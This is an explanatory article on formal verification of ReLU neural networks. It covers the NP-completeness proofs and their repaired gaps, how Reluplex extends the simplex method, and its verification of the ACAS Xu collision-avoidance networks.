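# The 2017 neural network verification tools and the size of network they could handle

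## What were the tools asked to prove, and what could be proved before 2017?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given range. It is a young branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how aircraft makers already rely on such proofs when they certify ordinary flight software. Until 2017, programs could fully verify neural networks of at most a few dozen units.

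Four tools then raised the limit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver of the same name, and *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet. AI2 followed at a security conference in May 2018. Its successor, ERAN, grew out of parts that its developers published in 2018 and 2019, so "the 2017 tools" is a slightly loose name for the group. All four check whether any input in a given range can make a network's output break a stated rule.

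### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Write V₁ for the list of input values and Vᵢ for the list of values in layer i. Each later layer computes

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, Bᵢ is a list of biases, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) acts on each entry separately. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts afterwards, so a verifier can treat them as constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, allows for this by letting each layer apply either the ReLU or nothing at all.

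A property consists of a condition on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) writes it as P_in ⇒ P_out, meaning that whenever the inputs meet the first condition, the outputs must meet the second. In the basic form of the problem, both conditions consist of linear constraints, which compare weighted sums of variables with a constant. An example is "If every input lies between 0 and 1, output 3 is larger than output 4." The requirement "If the picture shows a dog, the output for dog is the largest" can't be expressed this way because nobody knows how to write inequalities that define which pixel values make a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network.

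Running the network on a great many inputs cannot prove a property of this kind. Earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that even this many cannot rule out a fault in a network whose inputs vary continuously. A small construction shows why. Three ReLUs are enough to compute

k · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)]

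which is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2w, where it climbs to a peak of height kw and drops back. With w small enough, the spike fits between any two neighbouring test points, and k can make it as tall as one likes. Every test passes and the property is still false. A limit on how steeply the output can change would rescue the tester, but such a limit is itself a claim about the whole region, and somebody has to derive it from the weights.

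Testing every possible input is impractical, even though digital inputs are finite in number. A small greyscale image, 28 × 28, has 784 pixels. If each pixel can keep its value or move one grey level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images to test, a number with 375 digits.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the revival of interest in proofs about networks to two papers from 2014 and 2015. Those papers showed that even the best image classifiers of the day could fail on adversarial examples, which are correctly classified inputs that have been minimally changed to cause an error. Developers can search for adversarial examples and add them to the training data, but if a search finds none, it may simply have been too weak. *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed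 to* (2017), a blog post from a group at Intel Labs that worked with the Reluplex team, explains that fast methods for finding adversarial inputs already existed, but a solver can also show that a given neighbourhood contains none.

The corresponding property is local robustness. Following Katz and colleagues, a network is δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ with

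‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ.

The expression on the left is the maximum norm, the largest change in any single input value. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, δ = 0.1 means that all pixels can change at once, each independently by up to 0.1.

This norm suits the tools because it describes a box, whose limits xᵢ − δ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δ are linear for each input. Euclidean distance would give a ball, whose curved surface can't be described exactly by a finite set of linear constraints. Keeping the label is also a linear condition, since it only requires one output to stay larger than the others. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one x, so every image needs a separate proof.

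### Searching for a counterexample

To check a property, a verifier keeps the limits on the inputs, negates the condition on the outputs, and searches for an input that satisfies both. Such an input is a counterexample. If one exists, the answer is SAT (satisfiable) and the property fails. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the property holds for every input in the region.

Negating a property can produce several conditions to check. Suppose a digit classifier should assign the label 3 to every input in a box. The property fails if any of the nine other outputs is at least as large as output 3, so its negation is nine conditions joined by "or". A verifier can check these one at a time, and it proves robustness only if all nine are UNSAT.

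A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement of all formal methods and classify neural network verifiers by completeness. Reluplex and Planet are complete, at least if one ignores rounding errors. AI2 is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that is true. Completeness makes verification slower, and according to Urban and Miné, complete methods generally need several hours for networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons.

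### A network with two hidden units

All of this fits into a network small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

It has one input, two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, no biases, and an output that adds the two units together. It computes |x|. (Katz and colleagues use the same network as their running example and describe its output as always identical to its input. Their equations in fact give |x|, and the two agree on the inputs from 0 to 1 that their worked query allows.)

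An example of a property to prove is "if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1". A ReLU has two phases: active, when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive, when its input is negative and becomes 0. An input of exactly zero fits either phase. Once a unit's phase is fixed, the unit is a linear equation. Two units give four combinations of phases to check.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs that fit | Output | Largest y for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
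|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | y = x | 1 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | y = −x | 1 |
| active | active | x = 0 only | y = 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 only | y = 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard software solves even large linear programs efficiently. In every row, y is at most 1, so the search for a counterexample returns UNSAT. With the tighter property y ≤ 0.5, x = 0.8 in the top row is a counterexample, so the search returns SAT.

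An incomplete verifier could skip the table and track only the lowest and highest value of each unit. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This proves y ≤ 2 with very little computation, but it cannot prove y ≤ 1, because the intervals do not capture that the two units are never both large for the same input.

With n ReLUs the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is an upper limit on the number of cases a verifier must consider. Two of the four rows above shrink to a single point, and in a larger network many combinations of phases fit no input. A narrower input region can also reduce the number of cases. For 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1, the first unit is always active and the second always inactive, so there is nothing to split. A verifier has to consider both phases only for an unstable ReLU, which is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. The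 problem is still NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. The aircraft networks that Reluplex became known for verifying have 300 ReLUs each, so the table for one of them would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

### Before 2017

Who first verified a neural network depends on what counts as verification. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) credits Zakrzewski, whose work on networks with one hidden layer dates from 2001. In a survey, Leofante and colleagues reply that Zakrzewski's method was analytical and had no verification algorithm. They instead credit a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey.

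That paper, Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, concerns a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. Its three hidden units computed a smooth S-shaped logistic curve where later networks would use a ReLU. The tool covered the curve with a staircase of boxes and passed the result to a general solver. If the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, the tool made the boxes narrower and tried again. All the training positions lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. The tool proved that the network's prediction never went beyond 0.575 metres, and found inputs that pushed it past 0.55. On an easier check, with a limit of 0.65 metres, making the boxes a hundred times narrower raised the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

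Growth from there was slow. Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up in 2012 reached 20 hidden units. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, took on a controller for the cart-pole problem, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. Ehlers puts the size of network at which that problem was already challenging at 26 nodes, even though the team had extended a leading solver for the purpose. (Ehlers also gives 6 nodes for the 2010 network. The original paper has six inputs and three hidden units.)

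Verification papers from around 2016 did handle larger networks, but with weaker guarantees. Bastani and colleagues avoided case splits by considering only a region where every ReLU keeps the phase it has at the chosen input. For the |x| network at x = 0.3, that means considering only positive inputs. Huang and colleagues handled a network with about 1.25 million parameters by replacing the continuous neighbourhood with a finite set of points. Katz and colleagues object that this method's UNSAT answers hold only if those points represent everything between them, which is a milder form of the problem with testing.

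General solvers stalled because there were too many cases to check. The usual choice was an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic can be true. One part of the solver picks a branch of every "or", and another checks the resulting arithmetic. A ReLU enters the formula as an "or": either the input is at most zero and the output is zero, or the input is at least zero and the output equals it. To show that the formula cannot be true (UNSAT), the solver has to rule out every combination of branches across all the units. Ehlers gives this search through combinations as the reason the problem was so hard even for modern solvers.

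A comparison by Katz and colleagues supports this for a different kind of general solver. They gave Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, eight simple queries about the aircraft networks. It answered three within seconds and timed out after four hours on the other five. Its logs showed that those five were the queries that needed case splits.

According to the Intel Labs post, progress was slow partly because researchers tended to use existing solvers as black boxes. This is a collaborator's view of a rival approach, but the network sizes support it. Wu and colleagues estimate that general-purpose solvers could handle roughly tens of nodes, while tools built specifically for neural networks could handle hundreds to a few thousand.

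## Why is verifying a ReLU network NP-complete?

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is a yes-or-no problem. Complexity theory classifies such problems by how fast the time to solve them grows with the length of their description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of that length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers assume that none exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

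In an appendix to the 2017 Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues tried to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The theorem is true, but each half of their proof has a gap. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out both gaps and closed them.

### Turning a formula into a network

The proof of hardness starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. If any such formula can be quickly translated into a verification problem with the same answer, a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

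The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose for now that the inputs can take no other values. Katz and colleagues then build the network from three small parts, which they call gadgets:

- Negation: 1 − x turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.
- Or: 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are the three literals of a clause.
- And: the sum of the outputs of all the "or" gadgets, which the property requires to equal the number of clauses.

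The "or" gadget uses a ReLU to cap its output at 1. If all three literals are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If one literal is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the gadget outputs 1. With two or three true literals, the ReLU's input is negative, so it still returns 0 and the output stays at 1. Without this cap, a clause with three true literals could make up for two clauses with none, and the final sum would not show whether every clause was satisfied.

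Take a formula with two clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Its "or" gadgets simplify to

y₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − max(0, a + b − c − 1)

and the network's output is y = y₁ + y₂. The formula is true exactly when y = 2.

| a | b | c | y₁ | y₂ | y | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |
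| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |

The other four assignments also make the formula true and give y = 2. A verifier that looks for an input with y = 2 is therefore solving the formula. The network needs only one ReLU per clause, so writing it down takes very little time.

### The step that fails

Real networks accept any number as an input, and linear constraints can't limit an input to the two values 0 and 1. Constraints that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. The network itself has to detect the intermediate values, and for this Katz and colleagues add one more gadget per input. They choose a very small number ε, restrict x to the range from 0 to 1, and compute

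max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε).

They require the result to lie between 0 and ε, and state that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1.

The gadget's condition also holds for x = ½. With ε = 0.1, both terms are max(0, −0.4), so the result is 0, which is inside the permitted range. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as their counterexample and add that, for any ε up to ½, every x from 0 to 1 satisfies the condition.

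This breaks the translation. The formula (a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a) has no satisfying assignment, but at a = ½ the literals of each clause add up to 1½, so both "or" gadgets output 1 and their sum is 2, as the property requires. Setting all the inputs to ½ makes every clause of any 3-SAT formula count as true in the same way, so the translation as printed in 2017 produces networks for which the correct answer is always SAT.

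Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and require the result to be exactly 0. The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½. That distance equals ½ at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else on the number line, so the inputs no longer even need limits. The repair amounts to setting ε = ½ in the old gadget and asking for its largest permitted value instead of the whole range. In the impossible formula, a = ½ now gives −½ and fails, while a = 0 and a = 1 pass this test but make only one clause true. The verifier's answer is UNSAT, as it should be.

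Katz and colleagues fixed the gadget differently in the 2021 journal version of their paper. According to Sälzer and Lange, that version left the other gap open.

### Certificates for a counterexample

The other half of the theorem says that the problem is in NP, so every "yes" answer must have a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues use the counterexample as the certificate and check it by running the network on it to see whether the output breaks the property. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and their argument doesn't limit how many digits those numbers need. If they needed exponentially many digits, just reading the certificate would take exponential time.

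Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, the phase of each ReLU. It takes one bit per unit, or 300 bits for one of the aircraft networks. Fixing the phases reduces the problem to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a counterexample exists, the phases it produces are a valid certificate, and if none exists, the linear program has no solution for any choice of phases.

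The missing limit on digits then follows easily. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so if a counterexample exists, at least one is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022) explain this in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an extended version of their paper, and it makes the original certificate valid. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that all such membership arguments are special cases of a theorem Sontag proved in 1985 about formulas built from linear inequalities.

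The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is bounded, so is the number of phase combinations, and a verifier can try them all in polynomial time, however many inputs and outputs the network has. Without ReLUs, verification is ordinary linear programming.

Only the SAT answer has a certificate of this kind, since no known form of short evidence works for every UNSAT answer. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, and proving a property is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network once (rounding errors aside), but checking a claim that none exists may take as long as the original search.

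### One hidden layer and simple weights

A natural hope is that hardness comes from depth, or from the odd weights in the construction. Sälzer and Lange rule out both. Their network with a single hidden layer merges the gadgets into one sum. For the two-clause formula above it computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + b − c − 1)

with every input between 0 and 1, and the property to search for is y = 3/2. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has eight. The first three terms add up to 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each remaining term subtracts something if its clause is false. At a = 1, b = c = 0 nothing is subtracted and y is 3/2. At a = b = c = 0 the first clause is false and y drops to ½. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs and a target of n/2.

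Hard networks exist even if every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. Zero can also be excluded if the two numbers are c and −c and the property may use arbitrary linear constraints. Sälzer and Lange correctly remark that practical networks easily meet these requirements, but this means only that the class of networks with such weights contains hard members, not that any particular trained network is hard.

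### Approximate answers

An approximate answer may be easier to compute. An algorithm can find a guaranteed lower bound on the size of the smallest change to an input that alters its label, instead of deciding whether a given neighbourhood is safe. If the true minimum is r₀ and the algorithm certifies r, the ratio r₀/r measures how loose the bound is.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that even approximation is hard for one way of measuring change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For scale, ln 10,000 is about 9.2, but the theorem describes how the ratio grows with n and doesn't give a figure for a network of any particular size.

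Weng and colleagues' proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Each input of the network stands for one set, and raising that input from 0 to nearly 1 selects the set. The output becomes positive only if the selected sets cover every element. The size of a change is the sum of the changes to all the inputs (the ℓ1 norm), so the size of the smallest change that makes the output positive is roughly the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that this number is hard to approximate.

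This proof does not carry over to the maximum norm, which defines the boxes in local robustness, because under that norm selecting every set takes no larger a perturbation than selecting one. Approximations can also still be good in practice despite the theorem. The same paper presents a fast method whose bounds, on small networks, came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum that Reluplex found.

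### Few inputs

All of these constructions use one input for each variable or set, so they leave open whether networks with few inputs, such as the five-input aircraft networks, are easy to verify. There is a good geometric reason to hope they are. Each unit in the first hidden layer changes phase along a flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). With d inputs, n such boundaries cut the input space into at most roughly nᵈ cells, which for small d is far fewer than 2ⁿ. Within each cell the first layer is linear, so the second layer's units also change phase along flat boundaries and cut the cell further. A verifier can list all the cells and solve linear programs in each.

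*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the running time of this method. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units, it takes about nᵏᵈ steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the problem. That is polynomial time when the number of inputs and layers is fixed, but the exponent is still large. Fifty boundaries cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 cells, so six hidden layers of 50 units, the layout of the aircraft networks, allow up to about 2 × 10³⁸ cells. That is about 10⁵² times fewer than the number of phase combinations, but still far too many to visit.

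A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent. Its running time might grow very quickly with d, but it would scale as the same fixed power of the network's size for every d. Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists, even for one hidden layer, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under it, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so listing the cells is essentially optimal in the worst case.

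The proof uses the three-ReLU spike that can hide a fault between test points. It starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has one input per colour. Spikes at certain values of an input represent the nodes of that colour, and spikes at certain values of the sum of two inputs represent the edges between two colours. Froese and colleagues choose the node values so that no two edges have the same sum. With three colours, the output can reach 6, one for each of three nodes and three edges, but only if the three nodes are all joined. Otherwise it stays at 5 or below. Each extra colour adds only one input, which ties the difficulty to the number of inputs.

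### A single input and a narrow network

Verification is hard again when a network has one input but many layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and very few units in each hidden layer. Verification takes polynomial time with one unit per layer, because the network can only compute a function that never changes direction and has few linear pieces. It is NP-complete with four units per layer, and its complexity with two or three is still an open question.

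Their construction packs a whole assignment into one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The number 7/16 is 0.13 in base 4, so it stands for "true, false". The layers read the digits one at a time and check the clauses in turn, so the network is deep rather than wide. It faces the same difficulty as the 2017 proof, since most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes and the network has to reject them. The idealised test is a map that sends x to 4x − 1 if the first digit is 1, to 4x − 3 if it is 3, and to 1 otherwise. Each application removes a valid first digit:

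7/16 → 3/4 → 0

A valid code of n digits reaches 0 after n applications of the map. The troublesome input ½ has first digit 2, so the map sends it to 1, where it stays. A ReLU network can't reproduce the map's jumps, so Bournez and colleagues use a continuous approximation that accepts only a tiny neighbourhood of each valid code. Two units per layer are enough to compute this approximation.

### Noisy weights

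The constructions seem to depend on exact coincidences, such as an output of precisely n/2. Trained weights are rarely so exact, so one might expect a little random noise to eliminate the hard cases, as it does in some other problems. For example, the simplex method for linear programming can be slow on specially built examples, and an analysis with random noise helped explain why it is fast in practice.

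Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not make exact verification easy in general. The proof uses networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. It reduces from a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment makes all the clauses true or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output before noise is added lies at least m/60 above or below the threshold in the property. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but it stays below this margin with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), so the noise almost always leaves the correct answer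 unchanged.

So no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. Soltanalian adds that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. An adversary still picks the network before the noise is added.

Wurm shows that verification becomes harder than NP, under standard assumptions, when the weights are uncertain and the verifier must allow for every value in a small range. This holds even for networks with no ReLUs, because unknown weights multiply unknown values and the constraints are no longer linear. Wurm also shows that looking for a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the network misbehave on any input containing it, is one level harder than checking robustness if the pattern's values come from a finite list.

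### What NP-completeness leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm is fast on every network and every property. The proofs use networks built by hand to encode satisfiability problems. Trained networks could be much easier to verify, but these results don't establish how often they are. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers handle many large formulas that come up in practice. Katz and colleagues make this comparison, and report that Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search.

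NP-completeness also sets no limit on network size. Suppose one verifier needs 2ⁿ steps for n ReLUs and another needs 1.01ⁿ. Both take exponential time, and NP-completeness is compatible with either. For 300 ReLUs, the first would never finish, while the second needs about 20 steps. At 10,000 ReLUs, the second is impractical too, with more than 10⁴³ steps. The practical limit depends on the algorithm, the network and the property. The record rose from a few dozen units to 300 in 2017 while the problem remained NP-complete, so the theorem can't explain why earlier tools stopped where they did.

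The theorem does not apply to an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove some true properties. Tracking intervals, as in the |x| example, takes time proportional to the number of weights. If a sound verifier could prove every true property in polynomial time, it would decide the problem and P would equal NP.

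## How does Reluplex work, and what did it prove about the aircraft networks?

Reluplex puts off case splits for as long as it can. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU constraints. It then corrects ReLUs whose outputs are wrong for their inputs, and splits only on those that repeatedly need correction. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the linear programming method that Katz and colleagues extended.

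### The simplex method

Simplex takes a set of linear equations, with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and looks for values that satisfy both the equations and the bounds. (The full method goes on to find the best solution, but a search for a counterexample can stop at any solution.) Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds, and simplex repairs those one at a time.

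Each equation has a single variable on its left, known as a basic variable. The program can change the non-basic variables, on the right, directly, and the equations then determine the basic ones. It uses two operations:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates every basic variable that depends on it.
- A pivot solves an equation for one of the variables on its right and substitutes the result into the other equations. A basic and a non-basic variable swap roles, and no values change.

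Suppose s = p + q, where p and q must lie between 0 and 1 and s must be at least 1.5. All three start at 0. The value of s is too low, but s is basic, so the program pivots to get p = s − q and then updates s to 1.5. This raises p to 1.5 as well, which is too high. Another pivot gives q = s − p, and updating p to 1 makes q equal to 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, so the answer is SAT.

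If s must be at least 3, the same steps lead to s = 3, p = 1 and q = 2, but now q is too high. Lowering it would take a smaller s or a larger p, but s is already at its lower bound and p at its upper bound. No repair is possible, so the answer is UNSAT. This is a proof because pivots rearrange the equations without changing their solutions.

### ReLUs that may disagree for a time

A linear equation can't express max(0, x), so Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables: b for its input, the weighted sum, and f for its output. Linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next. Reluplex stores the condition linking the two variables, f = max(0, b), separately and lets the current values violate it temporarily, just as simplex lets them violate bounds.

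Reluplex first repairs every variable that is out of bounds. It then picks a ReLU whose output f does not equal max(0, b), where b is its input. It either sets b to the value of f or sets f to max(0, b), pivoting first if the variable it changes is basic. This can push other variables out of bounds, and Reluplex then repairs those. If all variables are within their bounds and every ReLU satisfies f = max(0, b), the values describe a real computation of the network, and the answer is SAT.

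Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the network that computes |x| with two hidden units. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. On this range |x| is simply x, so the answer should be SAT. The network's equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. To get simplex started, each equation receives an extra variable that measures how far it is from holding:

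a₁ = b₁ − x

a₂ = b₂ + x

a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

All three have lower and upper bounds of 0, so any other value counts as a violation. The variables b₁ and b₂ start with no bounds, and f₁ and f₂ only have to be at least 0.

| Change | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
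| pivot a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ and f₁ disagree |
| set b₁ to the value of f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
| pivot a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

In the last row, f₂ = 0 is the correct ReLU value for b₂ = −0.5, so both pairs satisfy the ReLU constraint and x = 0.5 is the solution. The search repaired one ReLU once and did not split on any.

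Repairs alone can't settle every query. Suppose the input ranges from −1 to 1 and we want to know whether the output can reach 1.5. Each f is at most 1, so both must be at least 0.5. Matching f₁ requires b₁ = x to be at least 0.5, and matching f₂ requires the same of b₂ = −x. Repairing either pair breaks the other, so the program could keep making repairs forever.

Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Suppose it splits on ReLU 1 in this example. In the active half, x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0, f₂ is 0, and the output is at most 1. In the inactive half, f₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. The output can't reach 1.5 in either half, so Reluplex returns UNSAT without splitting on ReLU 2.

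The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends, as long as the simplex part chooses its pivots by a rule that prevents endless loops. In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every ReLU and solves a linear program for every combination of phases. Reluplex is complete because it can fall back on this exhaustive search, but its worst case is as bad as that of the general solvers.

### Fewer splits through tighter bounds

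The second half of the example used bounds as well as splits. Any equation limits the variable on its left. If z = 2p − 3q, with p and q between 0 and 1, then z lies between −3 (when p = 0 and q = 1) and 2 (when p = 1 and q = 0). Reluplex derives such bounds as it runs and uses each new one in the other equations.

Once the bounds on a ReLU's input lie entirely above or entirely below zero, Reluplex can fix the ReLU's phase without a split. Each split also tightens bounds elsewhere, which can fix more phases. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix the phases of the rest. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 30 splits in a row. If 30 were always enough, the search would have at most about a billion branches, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows in the full table.

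Tightening bounds takes time, so ordinary simplex programs do it sparingly. Reluplex tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and goes through all the equations once every few thousand pivots. The extra work is worthwhile because each ReLU it fixes can halve the remaining search.

When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of phases is impossible, and Reluplex has to undo one or more splits. Suppose it makes eight nested splits before finding a contradiction that follows from split 5. Splits 6, 7 and 8 did not contribute to the contradiction, so their untried halves would fail too, and Reluplex can go straight back to split 5. This technique, called conflict analysis, is standard in solvers for logical formulas.

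Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for finding counterexamples. If the input of a ReLU can fall only very slightly below zero, the program can ignore those values and treat the unit as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, but if it finds none, one may still exist in the part of the region it left out.

The implementation adds these parts to GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver, along with a small component that manages the splits. A query on a large network can take millions of pivots, so the program uses floating-point arithmetic, which is fast but can introduce rounding errors.

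### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of a new generation meant to improve on TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft carry today. Given the position and movement of another aircraft, the intruder, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

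An earlier design stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Developers trained neural networks to imitate the table. Reluplex verified an early prototype made of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers fixed nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained one network for each combination of these with the five possible previous advisories, which gives the 45 networks. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

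Between inputs and outputs are six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The number of weights and biases follows:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to hidden layer 1 | 5 × 50 + 50 | 300 |
| Hidden layers 2 to 6 | 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) | 12,750 |
| Hidden layer 6 to outputs | 50 × 5 + 5 | 255 |
| Total | | 13,305 |

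All 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters. At four bytes each, that is about 2.4 MB, which fits the reported figure.

### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues also ran four SMT solvers and Reluplex on the eight test queries that Gurobi had trouble with, using the same four-hour limit. For each query, the solver must determine whether one output of an aircraft network can reach a given value.

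| Solver | Queries answered | Time per answered query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi answered only three queries but was faster than Reluplex on them, so Reluplex's advantage is on the queries that make Gurobi split. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to slow exact arithmetic and a lack of direct support for ReLUs.

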